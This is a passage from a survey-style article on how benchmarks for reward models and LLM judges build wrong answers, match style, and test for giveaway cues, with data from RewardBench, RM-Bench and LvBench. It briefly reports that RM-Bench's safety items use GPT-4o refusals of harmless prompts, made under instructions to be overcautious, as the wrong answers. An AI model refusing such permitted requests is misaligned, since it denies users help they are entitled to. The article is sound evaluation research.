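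The main risk is that changing the prompt doesn't change the correct answer. If we replace "train" with "bus" in our example, the answer is still 20 m/s and the supposed distractor is correct. Zeng and colleagues relied on their manual check to catch such cases. Malik and colleagues used the same technique for the 495 "focus" items in RewardBench 2, each of which has three distractors written in response to altered prompts. They verified the method by hand but did not check every item.

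Distractors of this kind test a different skill than factual errors do. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on two different collections of preference data. The best model trained on the first collection scored 74% on factuality and 71% on focus, while the best trained on the second scored 63% and 94%. A benchmark could rank either model higher, depending on how its builder got the distractors.

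### Mistakes that many models share

When several models make the same mistake independently, it is likely to fool judges too, since most judges are also language models. A builder can look for such mistakes by having many models answer each question and counting how often each wrong answer appears. For example, if 25 m/s appears ten times and 1,200 m/s once, 25 m/s is probably the better distractor.

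The mathematics items in RewardBench 2 come from a pool of this kind, although Malik and colleagues do not mention choosing wrong answers by frequency. Eight models answered each prompt five times, and the most common answer became the provisional gold answer. A small language model marked which of the others matched it, and each item combines one matching answer with three that don't. If most of the models make the same mistake, this procedure makes their mistake the gold answer and the correct solution a distractor. Malik and colleagues checked all 183 items by hand, partly because they had seen the small model make grading errors.

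Researchers can also ask a language model to write wrong answers that imitate common mistakes. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on formal, computer-checkable proofs, does this for one of its five types of distractor. The researchers asked a model for long, sophisticated-looking proofs containing errors that language models often make. They had to choose these errors in advance, so the method can miss mistakes that nobody has described yet.

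### Planted against natural errors

Frick and colleagues argue for using errors that language models make naturally. In training, a reward model scores a language model's own attempts, including any mistakes. Errors created by altering a correct answer or its prompt may look different from natural ones, so a reward model could learn to recognise the created errors and still miss the natural ones.

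Planting errors gives researchers control over the kind of mistake they test. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) measured whether people could find the mistake in a chain of reasoning. The researchers needed the same kind of mistake in six different layouts, which natural errors don't provide, so they planted one error per chain and checked each by hand. Li, Liu and colleagues say they know of no benchmark of natural answers with labels for omissions or overclaims. Without planting, we couldn't measure those errors separately.

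Some methods fall between the two. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, has a middle category for errors that a model makes under deliberately arranged conditions. Belikova and Rykov treat a detector's score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark, and warn against comparing scores from benchmarks whose errors have different origins.

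Several studies have tested the same system on natural and planted errors, and most found the planted ones easier. Malik and colleagues built three versions of their factuality set, one with only natural distractors, one with only prompted distractors, and one with a mixture. The natural version was the hardest for reward models. They used the mixture anyway, with 213 natural and 269 prompted cases, because natural errors alone would have given them too few items.

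*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) evaluates a system that turns questions into database queries and holds back low-confidence answers. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The system held back 70 to 90% of the altered answers for the kinds of error that a judge had to catch, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the system had also held back about a third to two-fifths of the original answers. Among answers it had originally let through, it held back 70 to 91% of the altered versions.

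In the clinical-notes study, a judge scored 0.939 on invented or incorrect statements that the researchers had planted, and 0.827 on a set of errors curated by physicians. The two sets contained different notes, which could explain some of the gap. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI system that reviewed scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had planted.

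Carefully filtered planted errors can be harder to spot than random natural ones. GPT-4 scored much higher on LLMBar's ordinary pairs than on its constructed ones, but Zeng and colleagues selected the constructed pairs because they fooled ChatGPT, and did not select the ordinary pairs for difficulty. The gap therefore doesn't show that planted errors are harder in general.

Step-level benchmarks also don't settle whether planted errors or natural ones are easier to detect. ProcessBench uses solutions that language models wrote, with experts marking the first wrong step, while PRMBench uses planted errors. *GPRM* (2026) reports results on both, but the two benchmarks measure different things. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that ProcessBench combines a system's accuracy on flawed solutions, a, with its accuracy on fully correct ones, c, as 2ac / (a + c), so a system that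 finds fault with everything scores zero. PRMBench has its own measures for each group of errors, so a higher score on one benchmark than on the other doesn't show which errors are easier to detect.

*OptArgus* (2026), which studies errors in turning a described problem into a mathematical optimisation model, has a better design for this purpose. The researchers started with 484 verified problems. They planted errors to make one test set, and for another they had 13 models attempt the same problems, with experts marking the mistakes. Because both sets use the same problems, subject matter cannot explain a difference between them.

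Planted errors may be easier to spot simply because they differ from the mistakes models actually make. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) suggests that imitating those mistakes more closely may not be enough to fix this. The researchers wrote a program that imitates a model's mistakes in multiplication. For each of 100 real errors, they generated 10,000 imitations at the same point, and nearly all of the real errors appeared among them. Training on the imitations still failed to teach the model to correct itself. This result is about training, so it is only indirect evidence about tests for judges.

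On this evidence, a judge's accuracy on planted errors is a poor estimate of how often it will catch real ones, and usually too high. It is more useful for finding which types of error the judge misses. A benchmark meant to do both needs planted and real errors, scored separately.

### Whether the writer has an advantage as judge

A model acting as a judge might more easily spot wrong answers that it wrote itself. Zeng and colleagues raised this worry about the 47 pairs with GPT-4's deliberately bad answers, but their results show no sign of it. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 76.6% on those pairs and 75% on a set the researchers wrote by hand.

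Li, Liu and colleagues checked JUDGEREVA-STANDARD in the same way. GPT-4o wrote all the flawed answers, yet it came sixth of the seven judges, scoring 79% overall. It beat the average of the five non-OpenAI judges on only one of the four error types, omissions. This rules out a large advantage, but GPT-4o might have done worse on flawed answers from another source.

In a second test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the items, 50 per error type, using the same instructions. GPT-4o rated the new errors about as subtle as the old ones, but every judge was less accurate on them. The table gives each judge's accuracy on the full benchmark and its average drop across the four error types when Claude's flawed answers replaced GPT-4o's.

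| Judge | Overall accuracy (%) | Average fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 23 |

If GPT-4o had been especially good at spotting its own planted errors, it should have lost more accuracy than a similar judge when those errors were removed. Llama 3.3, which is about as accurate and unrelated to GPT-4o, lost the same amount. Claude Sonnet lost the least, which could mean that it had some advantage on its own distractors or that stronger judges handle harder errors better.

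The choice of writer greatly affected the scores, though. Accuracy on fabrications fell by 22 to 40 points, depending on the judge. The judges' ranking hardly changed for three of the four error types, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1. For omissions the correlation was only 0.25, but the judges' scores on Claude's omissions were within 10 points of each other, so small differences could reorder them.

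Two studies from other fields also found no advantage. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to plant errors and later to find them, and the researchers noticed no particular bias towards it. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) used multiple-choice questions with one distractor written by an expert and two by Qwen3-VL-32B. If Qwen models could recognise the machine-written options, the expert's distractor should have drawn a larger share of their mistakes than of other models' mistakes, but it drew 21.0% for Qwen models and 22.9% for the others. The machine-written options were also more tempting, each drawing about 39% of all mistakes, against 22% for the expert's.

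A model can even be at a disadvantage when it judges its own natural errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 20 points lower on JudgeBench pairs made from its own answers than on pairs made from GPT-4o's. A likely reason is that a model that makes a natural error may make the same mistake again as a judge, whereas a model that plants an error works from the correct answer.

Reward models can have a related problem. Malik and colleagues had eight models answer 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models ranked text from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. If that language model wrote the distractors and a different one wrote the gold answer, the reward model would be at a slight disadvantage. Taking both answers from the same model avoids this.

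## Matching the style of right and wrong answers

If length, tone or another feature of style reveals which answer is right, a judge can choose correctly without finding the error, however well hidden it is. Benchmark builders can match the style of the two answers, or vary the style of both so that these features favor the wrong answer as often as the right one.

### How much a cue can add to a score

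Suppose a judge knows the correct answer on a share k of the items. On the others it follows a cue, which points to the gold answer with probability c. Its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)c

A judge that knows the right answer on 40% of items (k = 0.4) and follows the cue on the rest scores 70% if the cue is right half the time (c = 0.5) and 88% if it is right 80% of the time. Assuming that the judge guesses whenever it doesn't know, the 88% would imply a k of 0.76, nearly twice the real value. Cues can also reverse a ranking, because a better judge with k = 0.6 that ignores the cue and guesses scores only 80%. If the cue usually points to the distractor, say with c = 0.2, the judge with k = 0.4 scores 52%, about the same as if it guessed on every item.

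The formula assumes that the cue affects the judge's choice only when the judge can't identify the right answer. But a reward model combines everything into one score, so a cue can also outweigh an error that the model detects. *RM-Bench* gives an example about the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to the same sentence made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement". Adding a seven-word clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, a gain nearly twenty times the 0.01 lost to the error.

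### The kinds of cue

The table shows how the main cues might appear in answers to the train question from the first section, where 20 m/s is correct and 25 m/s is wrong.

| Cue | Gold answer | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two sentences of working | "25 m/s." |
| Formatting | Numbered steps, result in bold | One plain paragraph |
| Level of detail | "Dividing by 3.6 gives 20 m/s." | "After conversion, this is 25 m/s." |
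| Hedging | "The speed is 20 m/s." | "The speed is probably around 25 m/s." |
| Admitting the error | "Dividing by 2.5 hours gives…" | "Mistakenly dividing by 2 hours gives…" |
| Authorship | A person's note: "180/2.5 = 72, so 20 m/s" | A model's: "To find the average speed, we first need to…" |

Hedging and admissions of error are mainly a risk with planted errors, because the model that writes the wrong answer is instructed to make a mistake and may mention this in the answer. The other cues can appear in any benchmark.

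*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research finding that the longer answer is preferred 56 to 63% of the time in open collections of human preferences. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild preference into a strong one. They therefore score higher on benchmarks whose gold answers are longer and lower on those whose gold answers are shorter.

Nobody can list every cue in advance. *RM-Bench* reports a reward model that favoured answers containing only code, and suggests that others may respond to stock phrases such as "think step by step".

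### Human solutions against machine solutions

In the mathematics items of RewardBench, right and wrong answers differ in style because they have different authors. Humans wrote the right answers, and a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through RLHF wrote the wrong ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that the human solutions average 218.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the machine-written ones 407.1. People leave out steps that they do in their heads. For example, one problem asks for the smallest k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution reaches the correct answer, 900, in two lines, while GPT-4 starts by explaining why the prime factors are needed and reaches a wrong answer, 225, after eight steps.

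To see how this affects scores, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each human solution as a step-by-step solution. They ran 14 reward models on the original pairs and on pairs that combined the rewritten solution with the same distractor. In another version, they also replaced the distractor with a wrong solution from a randomly chosen model. The table gives the accuracy of six of these models, in per cent.

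| Reward model | Human gold, GPT-4 distractor | Rewritten gold, GPT-4 distractor | Rewritten gold, random model's distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 20.2 | 50.6 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9 | 98.4 | 42.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 68.9 |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 79.9 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 65.2 | 88.9 |

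Oasst's score fell 75 points when only the wording of the correct solutions changed, so its original 95.1% cannot have come from checking the mathematics. The same change raised GRM-Gemma's score by 31 points. When the wrong answers came from random models, both scored near or below chance, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM ranked first, up from eleventh of 14 on the original pairs.

Rewriting the gold answers alone did not solve the problem. Skywork-Reward scored 98% both before and after that change, then fell to 68.9% when the distractors changed as well. GPT-4 without RLHF has a recognisable writing style, and Kim and colleagues report that the lengths still differed after the rewriting. Some of the fall may be due to new errors in the new distractors, which may be harder to spot.

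The scoring method can also add a length cue. Some of the models in the table are process reward models, which give each step a score between 0 and 1. Multiplying these scores penalises long solutions. If every step gets 0.95, a three-step solution scores 0.86 and a ten-step one scores 0.60. Kim and colleagues instead used the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), which is 0.95 for both.

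### The repair in RewardMATH

The same group had already published a repaired benchmark, RewardMATH, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 rewrites the human solution, and other models supply nine wrong ones. The correct solution has to beat all nine, so the chance level is 10%.

Scores fell steeply in the results that *AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists for 11 systems on both benchmarks. The reward model ArmoRM dropped from 98.7% to 20.5%, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, dropped from 72.5% to 26.0%. The best system, the paper's own AceMath-72B-RM, went from 97.1% to 68.9%. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most language models that rated each solution separately scored close to zero, because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating.

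Style can explain only part of the drop, since beating nine distractors is much harder than beating one. Experiments by Kim and colleagues in 2025 help separate the two effects. With rewritten gold answers and distractors from random models, ArmoRM scored 67.5% against one distractor, 40.2% against three and 20.5% against nine. It had already lost 31 points with a single distractor, and it lost another 47 as the number rose to nine. Internlm2-7b-reward lost 20 and 38 points respectively.

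Human gold answers can also make a good reward model look worse than it is. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM scored 78.5% on RewardBench's mathematics items, which is low for that benchmark, but its 51.3% on RewardMATH was well ahead of ArmoRM. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have given lower scores to the human solutions because they lack the usual reasoning steps.

Some evidence suggests that RewardMATH scores reflect mathematical knowledge. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families and found a correlation of 0.83 between their scores on a mathematics test and on RewardMATH. But eight models is a small sample, and stronger models might also be better at ignoring style.

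RewardMATH still has an authorship cue. In the 2025 version of the one-against-nine test, GPT-4o wrote all the gold answers but only 5% of the distractors, so a reward model that simply gave GPT-4o's writing higher scores would do well. Kim and colleagues also built sets in which both the gold answers and the distractors come from randomly chosen models, which makes authorship a much less useful cue.

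### Making the two answers look alike

The most direct way to match style is to have one model write both answers, as in JudgeBench. *RM-Bench* does the same for its mathematics and code items, and the right and wrong answers are almost equal in length. They both average 720 tokens in mathematics, and they average 664 and 658 tokens in code, including explanations. But using one model doesn't guarantee similar lengths. In Frick and colleagues' coding pairs, the correct program was usually the less verbose one.

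If the answers already exist and come from different authors, a builder can have one model rewrite both with the same instruction. Both need rewriting, as the Skywork-Reward result above suggests. The rewriting model must also preserve the error, but it tends to correct mistakes. For example, it may restore the 2.5 when restating a solution that divides 180 by 2 instead of 2.5, so the builder has to check correctness again after the rewrite.

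A program can then count the words in each answer and send back any distractor whose length differs from the gold answer's by more than, say, 10%. The limit should apply to each pair, because the average lengths can match even when length reveals the right answer. For example, if every gold answer has 50 words, and half of the distractors have 40 and half have 60, a system could get every item right by choosing the answer with 50 words.

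Limits on length do nothing about hedging or admissions, so builders who plant errors also need to put those in the prompt. For the train question, the model might receive the correct solution with these instructions:

> Write a second solution that divides by 2 hours instead of 2.5, and carry this mistake through to the final answer. Keep the number of steps, the layout and the confident tone of the original, and stay within three words of its length. Do not mention, hint at or correct the mistake, and do not state the right answer.

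Suppose the gold answer is "The average speed is 180 km ÷ 2.5 h = 72 km/h. Dividing by 3.6 gives 20 m/s." A model that follows the instructions would return "The average speed is 180 km ÷ 2 h = 90 km/h. Dividing by 3.6 gives 25 m/s." The two answers have the same structure and differ only in the numbers that the mistake affects. A model given only the first sentence of the instructions might write "If we mistakenly take the time to be 2 hours, we get roughly 25 m/s", which a judge could reject without doing any arithmetic.

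For its chat items, *RM-Bench* prompts GPT-4o to describe the error first, then write the altered text, and finally list the wrong words. This gives the model a separate place to explain the mistake, which should make it less likely to do so in the answer itself. The prompt includes 23 worked examples, but not all of them follow the instruction to introduce one error. In one, a text about the Chinese city of Changchun gives both the wrong province and the wrong kind of sports. Human annotators then checked that each gold answer was correct and each distractor wrong. Only 183 of 519 prompts passed, and the finished benchmark has 129 chat items.

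### When prompts fail to remove the cues

Asking a model for matched wrong answers doesn't always produce them. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) needed four wrong options for each of the roughly 20,000 questions on films in *LvBench*, and first tried to get them from ChatGPT. One prompt gave ChatGPT the question and the correct answer and asked for wrong answers of about the same length. Another gave it only the correct answer and asked for four variations, each with one or two characters, objects or events changed.

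The wrong answers from ChatGPT were often much longer or shorter than the correct one, and they resembled one another. One question asks why Lovett, the treasure hunter in *Titanic*, suddenly feels down. The correct answer starts with "Because", while the wrong ones all restate the question before giving a reason. A system could pick the correct answer by its different wording, without using the film.

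Zhang and colleagues tested a small video model, FrozenBiLM, on three versions of the benchmark. With five options, guessing gives 20%.

| Source of the wrong options | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from question and answer | 79.6 |
| ChatGPT, from the answer alone | 54.2 |
| Human annotators | 31.5 |

The formula from the start of this section gives a rough idea of how strong the cues must have been. If the human options contain no cue, the model could answer about 14% of the questions and chose at random on the rest. To reach 79.6%, it would have had to pick the right option on about 76% of the questions it couldn't answer. This somewhat overstates the effect of style, because some of ChatGPT's options may also have been implausible. The model scored 31.5% after fine-tuning on LvBench's training questions. If the other two scores also came after this fine-tuning, the model had thousands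 of examples from which to learn the cues.

Creating several distractors by making small changes to the correct answer can introduce a new cue. Each distractor differs from the correct answer in one place, but two distractors usually differ from each other in two. The correct answer is then the most similar to the others, and a system can find it by comparing the options. This could partly explain why FrozenBiLM still scored 54.2% on the variations.

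Zhang and colleagues stopped using ChatGPT and had people write the wrong options instead. Annotators had to match the length of the correct answer, change at least two parts of long answers, and revise any option that a program rated as too close in meaning to the correct one. In the finished benchmark, correct options average 17.5 words and wrong ones 17.4. For questions about when something happens, a program picked four other time intervals of the same length as the correct one, so length gives no clue to the answer.

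Current models follow instructions much better than ChatGPT did in 2023, so the same prompts would probably work better today. Some builders now rely less on wording and derive distractors from structured facts. *Programming with Data* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extracts concepts, relations and chains of reasoning from textbooks, then makes wrong options by reversing a relation, swapping in a closely related concept, or cutting a chain short. The first two changes should barely affect an option's length, but the third could shorten it if the option spells out the steps.

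### Crossing styles instead of equalising them

RM-Bench takes a different approach, and deliberately includes pairs whose styles differ. It has 1,327 items in four domains:

- **Chat** (129 items): GPT-4o answers a factual question, and the distractor is the same answer with a planted error.
- **Mathematics** (529) and **code** (228): both answers are GPT-4o's own attempts, which a program has marked right or wrong. In one code item, the wrong program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14 when the task requires 15.
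- **Safety** (441): some prompts only sound dangerous, such as one about killing an enemy in a video game. There the gold answer helps and the distractor refuses, because GPT-4o had instructions to be overcautious. For harmful prompts, the gold answer is GPT-4o's refusal, and the distractor comes from a Llama model without safety restrictions.

GPT-4o's answers are usually detailed and use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting from each answer and summarise the plain version. Every gold answer and every distractor therefore exists in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing each version of the gold answer with each version of the distractor gives nine results per item.

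| | Concise distractor | Detailed distractor | Markdown distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concise gold** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Detailed gold** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Markdown gold** | easy | easy | normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the comparisons in which the gold answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the distractor, and hard accuracy covers those in which the distractor is longer or more heavily formatted. A system that always preferred the fancier answer would get 100% on easy comparisons, 0% on hard ones and about 50% on normal ones. Its average would be about 50%, the same as guessing.

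The benchmark's best-known result is an accuracy of 46.6% under style interference, which is worse than guessing. The abstract presents this figure as an average for state-of-the-art models, but it is the accuracy of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, on hard comparisons. That model had the highest overall score at the time, 70.1%, with 89.0% on easy comparisons and 74.7% on normal ones. On hard comparisons, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Worse-than-chance results were still common, as 13 of the top 20 models scored below 50% on hard comparisons.

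These figures also show that the formula at the start of this section is too simple. If a reward model used style only when it couldn't tell which answer was correct, its normal accuracy would be halfway between its easy and hard accuracies, which is 67.8% for Skywork-Reward. The actual figure is 6.9 points higher, so on some items the model ranks the correct answer higher when the styles match but prefers the wrong answer when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted.

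A style bias can also produce high hard accuracy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had by far the highest hard accuracy of the top 20, 69.4%, but only 57.5% on easy comparisons, so it seems to score short, plain answers higher. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style affects a model's scores and in which direction, and normal accuracy shows how well the model finds errors when style is no help.

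Some reward models score correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep verbosity from affecting the correctness score. *RM-Bench* tested one such model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

### Later scores

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench in 2026 to make a reward model less sensitive to style. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, on about 75,000 preference pairs. They estimated how giving each pair more weight in training would change the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. Then they retrained the model with weights chosen to trade accuracy on the easy comparisons for accuracy on the hard ones.

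| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14 points and easy accuracy fell by the same amount, while normal accuracy hardly changed. The new model relies less on style but is no better at finding errors. Reporting only the hard score would make this look like a large improvement in judging ability. The researchers also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so it is not an independent test. The model lost 1.4 points on RewardBench 2.

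In chat, hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, nearly equal to easy accuracy. In mathematics it rose from 21% to 35%, and in code it stayed at 29%. A second set of weights, which treated the domains separately, raised overall accuracy to 68.6%, with 52.6% on hard comparisons.

Other methods have also improved results on hard comparisons while worsening them on easy ones. Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM, which suppresses a reward model's internal signals for Markdown while the model scores an answer. In SteerRM's main tests, the model that improved most on hard comparisons gained 10.3 points on them and lost 5.5 points on easy ones. According to Wang and colleagues, the reward models most resistant to the effects of length and formatting are a series that other researchers trained on 26 million selected preference pairs.

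### Whether a short correct answer is really better

RM-Bench's hard comparisons assume that a correct answer is better than an incorrect one, whatever else it lacks. This is usually reasonable for mathematics and code. Someone who needs to know a train's speed is better off with the correct answer, "20 m/s", and no explanation than with a page of clear working that ends in 25 m/s.

In chat, the correct answer is less obviously the better one. In the example about Schrödinger's cat, the concise gold answer says only that the thought experiment illustrates superposition and that the cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The Markdown distractor wrongly says "entanglement", but it also describes the box, the radioactive atom and the poison. A reader who has never heard of the experiment might learn more from the flawed answer. If a reward model prefers it, the cause could be a bias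 towards length or a defensible view of which answer is more helpful, and the benchmark provides no way to determine which.

The restyling makes this worse because it also changes the content. The instruction for the plain version was to remove the Markdown and leave the content alone, but the gold answers in the safety domain shrank from 385 tokens to 172, far more than removing formatting marks would explain. The plain version of the Schrödinger answer leaves out the box and the poison. Shortening an answer this way can also remove the sentence that contained the error. Later audits have questioned some of RM-Bench's labels.

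The reweighting experiment shows that length is sometimes part of what makes an answer good. On prompts that only sound dangerous, the gold answer is a full reply and the distractor is a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that the reweighted model's normal accuracy on these prompts fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. They traced the drop largely to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Reweighting taught the model not to favour long answers, but it also made the model more likely to accept unhelpful ones.

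Kim and colleagues also object that three versions of one answer add little variety. They measured how much answers to the same problem differ in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Restyled wrong answers scored 0.0056, while wrong answers from different models scored 0.0265. The nine comparisons show how a reward model reacts to style, but they test it on only one error.

A builder who wants to keep the crossed design could remove the formatting with a program instead of a language model, so that the content stays exactly the same. For comparisons between short and long answers, people could check whether they still prefer the gold answer when the distractor is more detailed. If they don't, the pair would reflect taste and would not belong in a test of correctness.

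## Testing whether giveaways remain

Even with careful prompts and length limits, right and wrong answers may differ in ways that give away which is correct, so the finished set needs testing too. Some tests show only that such a cue exists, while others identify it or show whether reward models and judges respond to it.

### Hiding the question

If an item depends on its question, a system that sees only the answers should do no better than guessing. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, trace this test to two 2018 papers on natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues found that the writing process had left telltale words in the data. Poliak and colleagues showed that a model could use such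 cues to predict labels from the hypothesis alone.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, applied the idea to multiple-choice questions. They gave four language models the options without the question, plus 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. The questions came from ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B had the largest lead, 33 points on HellaSwag, where it picked the right ending 58.5% of the time.

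HellaSwag is the only one of the three in which people wrote the correct answers and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so authorship is a likely cue. Its builders had filtered out wrong answers that BERT could spot, but LLaMA-2 scored higher without the start of each story than BERT had scored with it. A benchmark can therefore pass this test with one model and fail it with a stronger one.

Song and Park repeated the test with three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each benchmark. They replaced every word of each question with a placeholder. All questions had four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The last column of the table shows how much of the models' accuracy above 25% remained after the replacement.

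| Benchmark | Accuracy with question (%) | Question hidden (%) | Lead that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73.3 | 58.0 | 68 |
| ARC | 91.4 | 40.5 | 23 |
| MMLU | 60.2 | 32.5 | 21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4 | 26.7 | 3 |

These results don't show how the models found the answers. Balepur and colleagues first checked whether the models had memorised the benchmarks. They showed each question with four copies of the gold answer, or with four empty options, so that only a model that had memorised the right letter could succeed. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline. They also had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so some of their success came from comparing the options.

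A model may also work out the question from the answer options. The options for the train item are 20 m/s, 25 m/s, 72 m/s and 1,200 m/s. A good reasoner could notice that 72 km/h and 1,200 metres per minute both equal 20 m/s, conclude that the question involves converting units, and choose 20 m/s.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether a model can infer a missing question from the answer options by having LLaMA-2 write a question to fit the options and then answer it. In 43 of 50 ARC items where this led to the correct answer, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. In 50 items where the method led to a wrong answer, none of the invented questions meant the same as the original. The researchers conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question does not prove that a model relies on superficial cues, though inferring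 the question explains only part of the accuracy they measured.

The item is flawed in both cases, because a system can pass it without dividing 180 by 2.5. Rewriting the answers in one style would remove an authorship cue, but the train item would need distractors that don't all point back to 20.

The test is harder to interpret for the long answers common in reward-model benchmarks. A judge can and should reject a solution with an arithmetic mistake, or a text with a false statement, even without seeing the question, so high accuracy on such answers is not evidence of a giveaway. The test is most useful for distractors that correctly answer a slightly different question, like the "focus" items in RewardBench 2, because these answers need not contain any errors.

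A builder can run the test on a reward model by leaving the prompt empty and scoring the answers alone. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on mathematics problems, which measures how much a solution's score changes without the question. A large change shows that the reward model uses the question, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark has cues, since the scores of the gold answer and the distractor could both fall by the same amount. To check for cues, a builder has to count how often the gold answer still scores higher than the distractor when the question is missing.

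### Training a classifier on style alone

A more specific test is to train a simple classifier on style features alone. If it can distinguish gold answers from distractors in examples it wasn't trained on, style is correlated with correctness somewhere in the set.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on their benchmark of 2,830 pairs, which covers arts, lifestyle and society. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a gold answer meant to suit a particular user by addressing a list of points the user cared about, and a distractor meant to avoid those points. Human raters found both answers good in general, with averages of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for the gold answers and 4.3 to 4.7 for the distractors. On the user's own points, the averages were about 4.9 for the gold answers and 1.5 for the distractors.

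The researchers trained two classifiers on 80% of the users and tested them on the rest. One used only the frequency of each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measures of the answer: its length, number of sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with that of two judges without access to the user's history.

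| System | Arts (%) | Lifestyle (%) | Society (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Length, sentences, vocabulary and punctuation | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

Neither classifier got above 65%, so Ma and colleagues are right that style alone does not reliably reveal the gold answer. But their conclusion understates how much style reveals. All six results are more than 11 points above chance, and the margin of error is 6 to 8 points, based on roughly 150 to 215 test pairs per domain. In arts, counting function words worked about as well as asking GPT-5.1.

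The classifiers had some advantage over the judge, GPT-5.1, because only they were trained on the benchmark's own pairs. Some of their success may also reflect content rather than style. For example, an answer that advises someone to talk to their supervisor will probably use "you" and "with" more often than one that sticks to technical matters. Still, the result suggests that a reward model trained on similar pairs could gain several points from style.

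If the classifier labels answers one at a time, its accuracy understates what a system could achieve by comparing the two answers in a pair. Suppose the classifier's scores for gold answers and for distractors follow two bell curves with the same spread, and the scores within a pair are independent. An accuracy of 65% on single answers would then correspond to about 71% on pairs.

A classifier can find only the cues that its features and model type can represent. In the earlier example, every gold answer had 50 words and the distractors had 40 or 60. Logistic regression, the method Ma and colleagues used, gives each feature a single weight, so it can learn that longer is better or worse but not that 50 words is best. It would learn nothing from length on that set, but a decision tree could classify every answer correctly. A classifier that only counts function words would miss a cue such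 as a bold heading.

### Searching for cues automatically

The classifiers above need someone to choose the features. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, leave this to a language model and then test its suggestions statistically. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for instance whether an answer has more than three bullet points.
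2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description. GPT-4o rewrites faulty code, and the program merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. The program runs every pattern on every example. In 70% of the data, it looks for patterns that occur with one label more often than chance would explain.
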